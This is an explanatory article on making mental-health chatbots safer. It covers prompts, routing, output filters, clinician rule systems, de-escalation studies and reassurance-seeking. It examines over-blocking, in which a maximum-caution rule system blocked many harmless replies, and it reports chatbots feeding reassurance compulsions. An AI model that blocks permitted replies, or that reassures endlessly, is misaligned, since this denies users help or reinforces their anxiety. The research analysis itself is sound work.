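A company can change a system prompt much faster than it can retrain a model, so the prompt is a convenient place to fix problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at replying to users who discuss suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat product. In tests of Claude Opus 5 and, later, Mythos 5.1, the safety instructions in that prompt also improved how the models handled harmful requests.

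The repair covers only products that use claude.ai's system prompt. A clinic that builds an app on Claude gets the model without those instructions and has to write its own. Anthropic tests replies about suicide and self-harm without a system prompt to see the model's underlying tendencies. Those results are a better guide for the clinic than the results with claude.ai's prompt, which are more relevant to people who use claude.ai.

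In *A Prompt Engineering Framework for Large Language Model–Based Mental Health Chatbots*, Boit and Patil recommend that a chatbot's prompt name the therapy to draw on, such as cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people examine and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The prompt should also set the tone and reading level, and rule out unverified medical information. They propose a way to test their framework but report no trial.

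Safety instructions alone may not prevent harmful replies, at least from small models. Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B a safety prompt and found that its refusals separated harmful dialogues from safe ones hardly better than chance. Much larger models follow instructions more reliably, but a developer who picks a small model to save money can't count on a paragraph of safety rules to make up for its size.

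### Choosing which model answers

A product can also hand a difficult conversation to a different model. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had found in tests that these models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to trick.

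The GPT-5.1 system card shows how quickly the best choice can change. Its scores are the share of replies to difficult conversations that did not break OpenAI's policies.

| Test | Fast GPT-5, August 2025 | Reasoning GPT-5 | Fast GPT-5, October 2025 | Reasoning GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm: intent | 89.3% | 95.9% | 89.3% | 95.8% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 85.8% | 97.9% | 94.3% | 95.0% |
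| Psychosis, mania or delusions | 25.1% | 46.6% | 94.4% | 68.4% |
| Emotional reliance | 68.8% | 81.2% | 98.6% | 78.5% |

When OpenAI announced the plan, the reasoning model scored higher than the fast one on all four tests. After the October update, the fast model scored far higher on psychosis and emotional reliance but still lower on self-harm. Sending the man to the reasoning model would then have been sensible if he was suicidal, but a user who believed that aircraft were stealing his thoughts would probably have got a worse reply from it. A router therefore has to recognise what kind of trouble the user is in, and developers have to recheck its choices whenever they update a model. By October, OpenAI said it routed sensitive conversations to "safer models", without specifying reasoning models.

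These figures also cast doubt on one of the October update's gains. In the October addendum, the score for self-harm intent rose from 87.4% to 93.3%, but in the later card, the August and October versions both scored 89.3%. A difference of a few points between two models may come from the test rather than the models.

Routing a user to a reasoning model delays the reply, because that model writes more before it answers. If the detector misses a user's distress, the user stays with the original model.

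### Approved content and two-way filters

To reduce the risk that a model invents something, a product can supply text that a clinician has already checked. The CBT app Limbic Care puts a layer of classifiers and clinical rules between the user and the language model. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) describes how this layer filters both the user's messages and the model's replies. The layer first checks the user's message for signs of crisis and questions about therapy, and changes the model's prompt accordingly. If the user asks about a therapeutic technique, it retrieves checked material from a library instead of relying on the model's own text. If it finds signs of a crisis, it redirects the user to crisis support. It then checks that the model's reply is clinically appropriate. According to Limbic's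 *Our Science*, this second check can also confirm that the model followed the layer's instructions.

Approved content works best for questions with a settled answer. *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* describes an earlier version of the app that went further, with GPT-4 guiding patients through exercises that clinical experts had written and each patient's own clinician had assigned. But the man whose wife has left hasn't asked a question, and no library contains the right reply to him. The model still has to write most of the reply, and even a sound breathing exercise could seem dismissive if it comes in the first sentence.

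McFadyen and colleagues ran a randomised trial of the app and found no difference in adverse events between its users and people who got a digital workbook. The trial tested the app as a whole and excluded people who said they were at risk of harming themselves, so it can't show how well the filter works for the users who need it most.

In a trial reported in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) compared a version of Woebot that generated some of its replies with one that followed fixed rules. They reviewed the generated statements afterwards and judged the guardrails very effective, and no serious adverse event occurred. But only 81 people used the generative version, for two weeks. Zero events in a group that size is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.6%, which would be far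 too high for a product with a million users.

### Checking the reply before the user sees it

A final check on replies can catch harmful ones that earlier measures missed. OpenAI uses classifiers to block replies that violate the model's safety training, with stronger protection for minors and logged-out users. In August 2025 it admitted that some replies had got through because a classifier had rated them as less serious than they were.

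Adding checks lets fewer harmful replies through but blocks more harmless ones. If two independent checks each missed 10% of harmful replies, only 1% would get past both. But if each also blocked 5% of harmless replies, together they would block almost 10%. In practice the checks have some of the same weaknesses, especially when the same language model runs them, so more than 1% of harmful replies would get past both.

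Safety checks also delay replies. The therapy company Grow Therapy runs its safety check on the client's message while another call to a language model writes the reply, so the client waits only for the slower of the two. The two can run at the same time because the check uses only the client's message. A check of the reply can't finish until the reply is written, so the product has to hold the text back or risk withdrawing words the user has already read.

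**EmoGuard** advises the chatbot instead of blocking it. In *EmoAgent*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) designed it for chatbots that play fictional characters. After every three turns, one module assesses the user's emotional state, another looks for distorted thinking, and another suggests how to steer the conversation. A manager module combines their findings into short advice for the chatbot, which can then soften its reply while staying in character. For the man, the modules might detect his despair, flag "nothing helps" as an overgeneralisation, and suggest that the chatbot ask what got him through the first week.

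The other half of EmoAgent, EmoEval, tests chatbots on simulated patients. GPT-4o plays a patient and, before and after a chat, fills in the PHQ-9, a nine-question scale of depressive symptoms scored from 0 to 27. When the score rises by three points or more, a language model acting as a psychologist looks for what went wrong in the conversation, and EmoGuard's modules get updated instructions.

Clinicians treat a worsening of at least five points as meaningful. Among simulated patients who talked to a chatbot playing a domineering chief executive, 9.4% got that much worse without EmoGuard and none did with it. For a character possessed by a demon, the share fell from 4.2% to zero.

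Those starting rates are uncertain, because an earlier experiment in the same paper, with 24 conversations for each character and style, produced rates of 29.2% and 8.3% for the same two combinations. If the rate without EmoGuard can vary that much between runs, some of the drop to zero could be luck. The PHQ-9, like the GAD-7, covers the past two weeks, so a short chat should hardly change it. The study had no real users, and the scores therefore measure how GPT-4o portrays a patient after such a chat. The chatbot also replies several times before the first advice arrives, so the advice can't improve those early replies.

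**GAUGE**, the method that Park and colleagues propose, uses the probabilities that the model already assigns to every possible next word at each step of a reply. It selects the probabilities of words in an emotion dictionary, including words that never appear in the reply. It then averages the logarithm of each word's probability over the whole reply. The resulting list, *z*, has one number for each emotion word.

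To learn what a harmful reply looks like, GAUGE processes dialogues that already carry a label of safe or harmful. It builds up a reference list, *λ*, by moving it towards the *z* of each harmful dialogue and away from the *z* of each safe one. It then scores a new reply by how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

risk shift = cos(*λ*, *z*) = *λ*·*z* / (‖*λ*‖ ‖*z*‖).

A score near 1 means the reply has a pattern like the harmful examples, even if every word is polite. A second score measures how strong the pattern is, to catch conversations that stay dark without getting darker.

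The calculation adds only 2% to 3% to the running time, but its accuracy is modest. Given one harmful and one safe dialogue at random, GAUGE ranks the harmful one as riskier 67% of the time, compared with 59% for Llama Guard 3 and 50% for guessing. On a set of 299 requests that a chatbot should refuse from a child, GAUGE let through 6% and Llama Guard 97%. The set contained no harmless requests, so the test doesn't measure how often either filter wrongly blocks them, and a filter that blocked everything would have got a perfect score.

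The most likely false alarms are also the most damaging. Park and colleagues warn that a sentence such as "I understand why you feel hopeless" may get a high risk score because of its negative words, yet a good reply to the man would probably contain a sentence like that. Park and colleagues also note that the dictionary lacks much of the slang and emojis that teenagers use. GAUGE also requires the model's internal probabilities, so a company that rents a model from another developer may be unable to use it.

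### Rules written by clinicians

With most of these checks, it is hard to find out why a particular reply was blocked. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, tried to make every decision traceable. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology corrected and finalised four rules for replies:

- If the user is in crisis or the conversation concerns self-harm, the reply must contain 988 or 911, the American crisis line and emergency number.
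- If the user's condition is at least moderately severe, the reply must suggest a licensed medical or mental-health professional.
- The reply must never give a dose of a medication it names, or instructions for taking it.
- If the conversation concerns self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not give a numerical target or affirm the behaviour. It may always acknowledge the emotion.

A program can't apply these rules to raw text, so a language model first answers sixteen factual questions, seven about the user's message and nine about the reply. For example, it grades the user's distress and records whether the reply names a medication. A simple text search overrides the model's answer to one question, whether the reply contains 988 or 911.

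Ordinary code then determines the severity and applies the four rules. Four of the facts are crisis signals, and if any of them is present, the severity is "crisis". Otherwise it is the higher of two grades, one for distress and one for how badly the person is functioning. If the reply breaks only the referral rule, the code adds a line about professional help to it. If the reply breaks any of the other three, the code replaces it with a fallback message.

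The same sixteen facts always lead to the same decision. The team used a solver, a program that checks logical statements, to prove seven properties of the rules. A separate program went through all 393,216 valid combinations of facts. These checks rule out contradictions in the rules, but a correct rule still gives a wrong result if the model gets a fact wrong.

The man's message shows how hard the questions of fact can be, because he could be talking about his life or about a breakup. One crisis signal is a sudden spike in distress, and the rule text covers almost exactly his words. "I can't take it anymore" counts as a sign of crisis if it refers to the person's life, but not if it refers to a breakup.

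The two clinicians also found such judgments difficult. They rated 94 messages independently, and Lyu and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance. Kappa for judging whether a rule was relevant was 0.59 for the crisis-resource rule, 0.50 for the referral rule, 0.88 for the medication rule and 0.72 for the rule against affirming harmful behaviour. The medication rule applied to only five messages, however. The clinicians differed on at least one point for 52 of the 94 messages, and the more experienced clinician's answer became the reference, so the rules are closer to one clinician's judgment than to a professional consensus.

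The team compared the system with an LLM judge on 294 conversations. Both used the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, and the same rule text, but the judge reached its verdict without the list of facts or the text search.

| | Rule system | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with 988 or 911 wrongly marked as lacking a crisis resource | 0 of 65 | 55 of 65 |
| False crisis alarms, going by the clinicians' labels | 39 of 81 (48.1%) | 23 of 81 (28.4%) |
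| Missing crisis resources overlooked | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Conversations sampled as plainly harmless in which it blocked the reply | 22 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Time per conversation | 14.0 seconds | 4.0 seconds |

The judge's 55 errors are strange because the replies contained a crisis number. When the team asked the same model, as one of the sixteen questions, whether those replies contained a recognised crisis resource, it answered correctly for 54 of the 55. It could find the number but failed to take it into account when applying the rule. The rule system cannot make this mistake because it uses a text search. Adding such a search to a judge would be easy and worthwhile.

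The judge did as well or better on the other measures. It raised fewer false crisis alarms, blocked far fewer harmless conversations, and was more than three times as fast. Fourteen seconds is a long time for someone in distress to wait, although a company could probably speed up a research system.

The system also treats some good replies as bad. In a crisis, a reply that gives a British user the number of the Samaritans, a helpline, breaks the first rule because it contains neither 988 nor 911. A reply that quotes a dangerous calorie target to argue against it breaks the fourth rule. The clinicians chose the American list deliberately, and Lyu and colleagues say that another country would need its own list, its own clinicians and new tests.

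### The cost of treating uncertainty as danger

Many of the needless blocks happen because the system assumes the worst when the model can't determine a fact. An uncertain crisis signal counts as present, uncertain distress counts as high, and an uncertain topic counts as self-harm. If the model can't tell whether the man means his marriage or his life, the system treats him as a person in crisis and replaces any reply that lacks 988 or 911.

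The team tested the system for false alarms on 500 borderline health questions from a benchmark for over-refusal. Most of the safety filters that the benchmark's makers had consulted judged these questions harmless. With the first version of the rules, the system blocked 30 replies (6%). The team then revised the rules to reflect the clinicians' decisions. They narrowed the definition of acute distress, which should have reduced false alarms, added self-injury without suicidal intent as a reason to require a crisis resource, and reworded the questions that the model answers. With the revised rules, the system blocked 80 replies (16%).

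The change was meant to make the system less sensitive but made it block more replies. Because the system records its facts, the team could find out why. When they applied the new rules to the old facts, only one of the 500 outcomes changed. When they applied the old rules to the new facts, the system blocked 74 replies. So 44 of the 50 additional blocks came from the reworded questions and six from the new rules. Under the old wording, the model had usually answered that there was no acute distress. Under the narrower definition, it left the answer undetermined in 56 conversations, and the system treated all 56 as crises and blocked the replies.

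Besides blocking replies, the system added a line about seeing a professional to another 364 (73%), nearly always because the model hadn't determined how distressed the person was or how well they were functioning. It left only 56 of the 500 replies unchanged. Adding the line once does little harm, but users will soon stop reading it if it follows three out of four replies.

Lyu and colleagues calculated how two other policies would have handled the same facts. If uncertain signs of danger had counted as absent, the system would have blocked 24 replies (4.8%). If every conversation with an uncertain fact had gone to a human reviewer, staff would have had to read 431 of the 500 conversations. Both clinicians chose to keep the policy of maximum caution after the team showed them its drawbacks and offered alternatives. No evidence yet shows whether this policy catches crises that the alternatives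 would miss.

Under the earlier rule for thresholds, an alarm is worthwhile if the probability of a crisis exceeds *c* / (*c* + *m*). Maximum caution means treating every possible crisis as certain, whatever its probability. Suppose, to invent a figure, that one in 200 uncertain conversations conceals a real crisis. Blocking all of them is then worthwhile only if missing a crisis does at least 199 times as much harm as needlessly replacing a reply. That may be true when the replacement is kind and useful, but it is harder to defend when a grieving person gets a generic message. A third option is to ask the user, "When you say you can't take it anymore, do you mean the breakup, or are you having thoughts of ending your life?" The answer would settle what the model couldn't determine, but the system can't ask because it judges one message and one reply at a time.

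Assuming the worst also doesn't protect users when the model is confident and wrong. The case of the man with the dog would probably have produced a clear set of facts, with no crisis signal and no distress, so the chatbot's congratulations would have passed.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that the system isn't ready for real users. If it flagged the man as being in crisis, it would send him a fallback message, but these messages are untested placeholders that the clinicians have yet to approve.

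## Calming an upset user

Blocking a bad reply helps an upset user only if the chatbot can offer a better one. Most methods for calming people follow roughly the same sequence. The chatbot first acknowledges the emotion without blaming anyone, then finds out what the user needs, and only then offers one manageable step.

Suppose a man whose wife left three weeks ago has told the chatbot he isn't thinking about suicide. It could reply that three weeks is a long time to feel like this. It shouldn't call his wife heartless or ask what he did to drive her away. It could ask whether he wants to talk about her or just get through the night. If he wants to get through the night, it could suggest one small thing to do now, such as texting a friend to arrange breakfast.

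The sequence draws on several traditions. In Nonviolent Communication, Marshall Rosenberg's method for resolving conflict, people describe what happened without judging it, then name the feelings and needs involved, and only then make a request. Acknowledging a person's feelings is also central to dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), which teaches skills for handling intense emotion. Tests of chatbots have adopted the same order. *EmoS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests voice models on skills including de-escalation, which it defines as putting empathy first when the pressure is high.

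Someone who is shaking with anger probably can't choose from a list of ten tips the way a calm person can, and some chatbots are designed to suggest only one step at a time. *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a stress chatbot that may recommend only one DBT skill at a time from a list of 48. It identifies the person's main difficulty, picks the matching group of skills, chooses one and explains why it fits.

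### Why the order matters

Users have to think to make use of advice, and people think less flexibly when they are very agitated. In *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents*, Bo, Feng and colleagues (2026) draw on older psychological work to argue that guidance given too early can make an unsettled person defensive. But comfort alone stops being enough once the person is ready to reflect and act. They also argue that people are least open to guidance when their arousal (level of agitation) is very high or very low.

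Bo and colleagues turned this idea into a formula for simulated users. If *a* is the user's arousal on a scale from 0 to 1, then

weight on guidance = B(*a*) / max B, and weight on soothing = 1 − weight on guidance.

B is a Beta distribution, here a curve with a single hump, and max B is its highest point. Two numbers that vary by user set the hump's position and width. If both are 3, a user with an arousal of 0.5 gets a guidance weight of 1. At an arousal of 0.9, the weight drops to 0.13, so the chatbot should focus almost entirely on soothing. The weight is also 0.13 at an arousal of 0.1, because someone who can barely get out of bed isn't ready for a new perspective either.

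A chatbot that Bo and colleagues trained with these weights scored 79.1 for improving the state of simulated users, compared with 66.9 for the best earlier method. But the designers built the simulated users to improve most when a reply matches the curve, so the result shows only that a model can learn the rule. Whether real people follow it remains untested here.

Studies of real people suggest that agitation and sadness respond differently to chatbots. In *AI as your ally*, Hu, Chua and colleagues (2025) had 150 people vent about a bad experience twice, once to a chatbot and once in a journal, a week apart and in varying order. Each chatbot session lasted ten minutes and concerned a frustrating experience with another person, according to Singapore Management University. People felt less anger, frustration and fear after using the chatbot than after journaling, but their sadness did not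 differ.

The University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) reports five studies with 1,233 participants. In situations that involved anger or fear, people found messages from language models more supportive than messages from other people, while in sad situations the two worked equally well.

One plausible explanation is that a quick, specific reply can reduce agitation, and a sad person has little agitation to reduce. "Let's slow things down" may help someone who is panicking but means little to a grieving widow who is sitting quietly. She may need company and a little encouragement instead. Neither study tested replies tailored to each emotion, so this evidence for treating the emotions differently is indirect.

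### Three techniques and when they don't fit

Marsha Linehan, the psychologist who developed dialectical behavior therapy, describes six levels of validation, or acknowledging that a feeling makes sense. The first two are paying full attention and reflecting the feeling back accurately. The next two are putting unspoken feelings into words and connecting them to the person's history. At the last two, the listener treats the feeling as a normal response to the situation and speaks as an equal rather than an authority. A chatbot can do most of this in a sentence or two, though it is unclear how well software can speak as an equal.

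*Managing Anger* (Li and Shih, 2026) cites a 2011 experiment by Shenk and Fruzzetti in which people performed a stressful task. Those who got validating responses had less negative emotion, a slower heart rate and lower skin conductance (a sign of less sweating) than those who got invalidating ones. The comparison doesn't show whether validation calmed people or invalidation upset them. Either would be a reason for chatbot developers to avoid replies such as "there's no need to be upset".

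Validation is the wrong response when the user wants the chatbot to agree with a claim. The chatbot can acknowledge an emotion by saying "You must feel betrayed," but saying "Your doctor betrayed you" would endorse an accusation it can't check. Validation can also sound fake. Some people who tried a stress chatbot found its imitation of empathy annoying, and one would have liked it to challenge them more.

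Grounding directs attention to the present, for example to the feeling of both feet on the floor or to five objects in the room. It suits high arousal because it takes very little thought, but it is a poor choice for someone who is emotionally flat and exhausted. Focusing on breathing may worsen panic in someone who is panicking because they feel short of breath. A patient with new chest pain needs medical help before any calming exercise.

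Cognitive reappraisal means changing how one feels about a situation by interpreting it differently. For instance, a user who is hurt that a colleague walked past without a greeting might consider that the colleague was worried about something. The chatbot can offer a new interpretation or ask questions that help the user find one. Reappraisal takes the most thought of the three techniques, so it belongs late in the conversation.

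Encouraging a user to reinterpret a situation is unsuitable when their first interpretation is correct. Someone whose partner threatens them shouldn't learn to see the threats as a sign of stress, and a patient with a worrying symptom shouldn't talk themselves out of seeing a doctor.

### A system that picks the strategy

The spoken-dialogue framework *ER-EDF* automates the choice between such approaches. It follows psychologist James Gross's three stages of emotion regulation: identifying whether an emotion needs attention, selecting a strategy and carrying it out.

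First, a speech model labels the emotion in the user's voice. A fixed table then converts the label into valence (pleasant or unpleasant) and arousal, and each combination has its own strategy. Finally, the system adds the strategy and recent turns of the conversation to the instructions of a second model, which writes the reply.

| Emotion label | Valence and arousal | Instruction for the reply |
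|---|---|---|
| Anger, fear | Unpleasant, high | Acknowledge the specific concern, stay calm and brief, don't mirror hostile wording, and offer a manageable next step if it fits |
| Disgust | Unpleasant, medium | Validate without exaggerating, and offer a relevant next step if it fits |
| Sadness | Unpleasant, low | Leave room for the feeling before trying to solve anything, then perhaps add a gentle question or a small offer of support |
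| Joy | Pleasant, high | Share the enthusiasm |
| Surprise | Mixed, high | Respond to the content, and ask if the feeling is unclear |
| Neutral | Neutral, low | Continue the conversation normally |
| Unknown | Unknown | Rely on what the user said, without guessing at a feeling |

The table is easy to inspect and correct, which matters in a health product. But it assigns an arousal level to each emotion label instead of measuring arousal in the voice. A man who is sobbing and pacing will probably get the label "sadness" and therefore a strategy meant for low arousal. Anger and fear also share one strategy, although a frightened person may want information and an angry person may want an apology.

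The labels are also often wrong. After extra training, the five models that the team tested picked the right one of seven emotions for only 51% to 56% of clips from the sitcom *Friends*. Yet when the team replaced predicted labels with correct ones in one system, its scores hardly changed. Perhaps a sensible set of rules helps even when the label is wrong. The automatic scores, which mostly compare replies with samples written by a language model, may also be too crude to show the difference.

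The rules mattered more than the emotion labels. Supplying the label alone produced about the same scores as an ordinary request for empathy, while supplying the rules alone raised them. Six reviewers also preferred the full system's replies in about 80% of comparisons. But they were judging replies to someone else's recorded speech, so the study doesn't show whether the speaker would have become calmer.

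### Testing a prompt for Nonviolent Communication

A developer who can't build such a system can put the sequence into a system prompt. Sun, Xu and Li (2026), in *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints*, wrote one for users who are in conflict with someone else. It tells the chatbot to:

- describe observable facts and not guess at other people's motives;
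- acknowledge feelings without endorsing blame, and avoid sorting people into good and bad;
- never encourage humiliating or publicly shaming anyone;
- be cautious about recommending confrontation, considering timing and differences in power;
- offer options instead of orders;
- ask questions before advising when important details are missing.

The prompt was tested on three small models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Other language models played users who were upset about problems at work, in relationships or in the community. Each conversation lasted five turns, and each combination of assistant, user and prompt ran 500 times. The model DeepSeek-V3 then classified the user as calmer, more hostile or unchanged.

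The three simulated users differed in how hard they were to calm. The easiest became calmer in more than 91% of conversations even with the standard prompt, so the new prompt had little room to do better. The table shows results for the most resistant user. The last column comes from a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Assistant | Escalated, standard → new prompt | Became calmer, standard → new prompt | Escalated according to the second judge |
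|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.4% → 56.4% | 24.4% → 26.6% | 75.6% → 66.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 70.0% → 62.0% | 21.6% → 25.0% | 80.0% → 70.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.8% → 76.4% | 11.0% → 17.4% | 85.6% → 74.0% |

The new prompt prevented about eight escalations in every 100 conversations, but most conversations still got worse. With Llama, most of the prevented escalations became stalemates instead, and only about two more users in 100 became calmer. The benefit was less consistent with the moderately resistant user, for whom escalation fell by six percentage points with Llama but by less than one with Mistral. The Mistral drop could easily be chance.

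Both judges found an improvement, so it probably isn't a quirk of one grader. The experiment doesn't show whether the same would happen with people, because the user's "resistance" came from the language model playing the role. Sun and colleagues chose Llama 3.1 8B as the resistant user after noticing that larger models held more firmly to the original grievance. An angry person may resist for different reasons, such as pain or earlier bad treatment. The experiment also had no third prompt that simply asked the chatbot to be calm and kind, so the improvement may not be due to Nonviolent Communication in particular.

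Sun and colleagues illustrate the effect with a not very convincing example, a manager furious about a missed deadline. They write that the standard chatbot went straight to practical solutions and that the user then threatened "consequences". In the transcripts they print, however, the standard chatbot opens by acknowledging the manager's frustration and asking for details. The manager who asks about consequences is talking to the Nonviolent Communication version, and does so at the end of the conversation, still worried.

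*All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) describes another simulation, closer to health care, in which four models talked to synthetic people who had just received a diagnosis. Other models inferred these people's perceived stress from the text of the conversation. Stress fell with all four models, but only GPT-4.1's result remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running several tests.

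### What one conversation does for real users

In *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues, 2026), 100 employees of a large American technology company each discussed a stressful situation at work with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o. Sessions averaged 23 minutes, and participants rated their own stress.

The chatbot asked eleven questions. The first seven covered the situation, the user's most troubling thought, the feelings that followed and what the user then did or avoided. The last four invited the user to reinterpret the situation, for example by asking how they might respond if they saw the problem as a challenge instead of a threat. The team put these last because people find it hard to re-examine an interpretation before they have laid out the thoughts and feelings attached to it. The chatbot acknowledged answers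 and asked for missing details, but left the user to come up with the new interpretation.

Among the 100 people, average stress about the situation fell from 3.38 to 3.09 on a five-point scale, equivalent to 29 people dropping by one point and the rest staying the same. People also came to see stress as somewhat less harmful. Their ratings of how demanding the problem was and how well they could cope improved slightly, but those changes could be due to chance.

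Without a control group, the study can't show that reappraisal caused the fall. People may feel better after twenty minutes of writing about a problem, or they may give the answer they think the researchers want. Some participants compared the session to journaling. Hu and colleagues' experiment makes the first explanation more plausible, because venting to a chatbot lowered perceived stress no more than writing in a journal did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also have no data from anyone who gave up partway, and those people may have found the session least helpful.

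Reappraisal did not suit some participants. One objected that the chatbot assumed everyone involved was reasonable, when the other team had already shown they weren't. Another disliked having to relive the situation after explaining it to colleagues. The eighth question is whether the trigger justifies the intensity of the person's thoughts and feelings, and someone who is still angry could easily hear that as an accusation.

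Li and Shih ran a larger experiment with comparison groups. They asked 1,208 American workers to describe something at work that had made them angry, then had GPT-4o help them see it differently over at least five exchanges. Half the conversations also included validation. Some participants knew they were talking to an AI, while others believed it was a human expert. The table shows the average change in anger, which people rated from 1 to 7 before and after the conversation.

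| What participants believed | Reappraisal only | Reappraisal with validation |
|---|---|---|
| They were talking to an AI | −0.92 | −1.18 |
| They were talking to a human expert | −1.24 | −1.49 |

Among people who knew the chatbot was an AI, validation reduced anger by a further 0.26 points, a small effect with a plausible range of 0.02 to 0.49. It made no clear difference to their negative emotions in general. Because everyone received reappraisal, the experiment can't show how much of the overall fall in anger came from the chatbot and how much came from the anger stirred up by remembering the event fading on its own.

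Believing they were talking to a human expert seemed to help people even more. But Li and Shih excluded 87 people who didn't believe in Emily Carter, which would exaggerate the advantage if those people were harder to calm. *Emotional Support through AI* (Hu, 2026) summarises a similar experiment with 279 people, which found comparable emotional benefits whether people thought they were venting to an AI or to a human. Telling users that they are talking to software may therefore reduce the benefit only slightly.

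The studies' findings on validation conflict. In the University of Manchester research, adding or removing validation made no difference to how helpful people found a message. Specific suggestions, such as a breathing technique or a practical next step, improved how people felt, whether a person or a language model had written them. *A Digital Shoulder to Cry On*, an earlier report on this work, reports 196 participants for the test of validation and 188 for the test of specific suggestions. A study of 196 people could easily miss an effect as small as the one Li and Shih found. Reading a single comforting message is also different from having a conversation about one's own anger.

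A developer can reasonably use both a sympathetic opening and a concrete step, but should expect the concrete step to help more. The right tone is less clear. Li and Shih told the chatbot to match the intensity of the user's feelings, use exclamation marks and claim to share the emotion, whereas *ER-EDF* recommends a calm, measured reply to anger. None of these studies compared the two tones. The people in them were mostly dealing with everyday frustrations, such as a missed promotion or an untidy shared house, so the studies offer limited guidance on seriously ill patients.

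### An angry and frightened patient

Suppose a woman writes to a hospital's chatbot: "My biopsy was nine days ago. They said a week. This is the third time I've asked, and you people obviously don't care whether I've got cancer. I'm shaking and I can't think about anything else." The table compares two invented replies, part by part. In both, the chatbot can't see her results but can message the clinic.

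| A reply that escalates | A reply that calms | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "Please try to stay calm." | "They told you a week, and it's been nine days." | An order to calm down treats her anger as the problem. The new opening repeats a fact she gave, so she doesn't have to argue for it again. |
| "As I explained earlier, the lab is very busy." | "I can see why you're angry, and it's frightening to wait for news about cancer." | The first version defends the hospital and implies that she wasn't listening. The second acknowledges both emotions without agreeing that the staff don't care. |
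| "No news is usually good news." | "I can't see your result, so I don't know what it shows." | The first version is a reappraisal that comes too early and has no basis. The second admits what the chatbot doesn't know. |
| "You could try deep breathing, exercise, journaling, less caffeine or talking to a friend." | "I can ask the clinic now when your result is due. Shall I do that, or would you like help with the shaking first?" | Five tips leave her to do the work, and none addresses the delay. The new version offers one action and lets her say if something else is more urgent. |

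The calming reply avoids a general question such as "What do you need right now?" because the user has already asked for her result three times, and the question would suggest that nobody had noticed. Sometimes a chatbot can find out what someone needs by using what they have already written and asking only about the part that is unclear.

If she chooses help with the shaking, the chatbot could suggest that she press both feet into the floor and name a few things she can see. If she asks it to contact the clinic, it has to send the message and tell her when to expect an answer. A chatbot that can't contact the clinic shouldn't offer to, because a second broken promise would give her a better reason to be angry than the first did.

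## When reassurance and agreement feed anxiety

The woman waiting for her biopsy result asked three times because nobody had told her anything. Other users keep asking after getting a clear answer, like the man with the lump in his neck, who had asked eleven times by midnight.

### The reassurance cycle

1. A frightening thought comes up, such as "this lump could be cancer".
2. The man can't bear the uncertainty, so he asks whether he is safe.
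3. The answer comforts him, and his anxiety drops.
4. Doubt returns. Perhaps he described the lump badly, or he notices that the answer was only "most likely".
5. He asks again, because asking helped last time.

The relief in the third step keeps the cycle going. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement: a behaviour becomes more frequent because it removes something unpleasant. No honest answer can end the doubt for good, since a chatbot can't rule out cancer from a description, and someone who hates uncertainty will concentrate on whatever chance remains. People who seek reassurance, or avoid what they fear, also don't find out that they could have coped with the fear, as *A Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Chatbot (Otis) for Health Anxiety Management* explains.

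Clinicians limit reassurance for this reason. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have unwanted, distressing thoughts and perform rituals, such as washing or checking, to relieve the distress. In exposure and response prevention, a standard treatment, they face the thoughts without performing the rituals. Asking "are you sure?" is often a ritual too, and a therapist who answered every time would be taking part in it.

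Health anxiety is persistent worry about illness that comes from misreading bodily symptoms. A doctor has to examine a new lump properly, but repeating the examination only for comfort tends to restart the worry. In panic disorder, people often fear that a racing heart means a heart attack. Suppose a woman whose doctor has ruled out heart disease still phones her sister during every attack. She may conclude that the calls keep her safe and never learn that the attacks pass without them. Therapists usually explain limits on reassurance beforehand and agree on them with the patient.

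Friends naturally limit how much reassurance they give because they get tired of giving it. *Unsupervised AI chatbot use may unintentionally reinforce psychiatric symptoms* (Dolan, 2026) reports an argument by the clinical psychologist Javad Abbasi Jondani that chatbots remove this limit because they never tire. He developed the argument partly by chatting with several systems as if he had various psychological difficulties, and has not yet tested it on patients.

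*Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* also points out that chatbots can give different answers to the same question. Suppose one answer in twenty mentions something alarming. A person who asks once has a 5% chance of seeing such an answer, but a person who asks eleven times has a 43% chance (1 − 0.95^11, if the answers are independent). A single alarming answer could undo the reassurance of the other ten.

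Some people with OCD recognise the cycle in their own chatbot use. *Reassurance Robots* (2026) analyses posts from an online forum, more than 25 of which describe using AI as part of a compulsion. The posters asked chatbots for reassurance, confessed to things they felt guilty about or had the chatbot make decisions for them. Many used clinical terms and wanted advice on how to stop. Elias Aboujaoude, who runs an OCD clinic at Stanford, told Crisis Now that such use had become more evident among patients over the previous six to ten months. These accounts show that the problem exists but not how common it is, because people whose chatbot use causes no trouble have little reason to mention it.

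### Chatbot use and health anxiety

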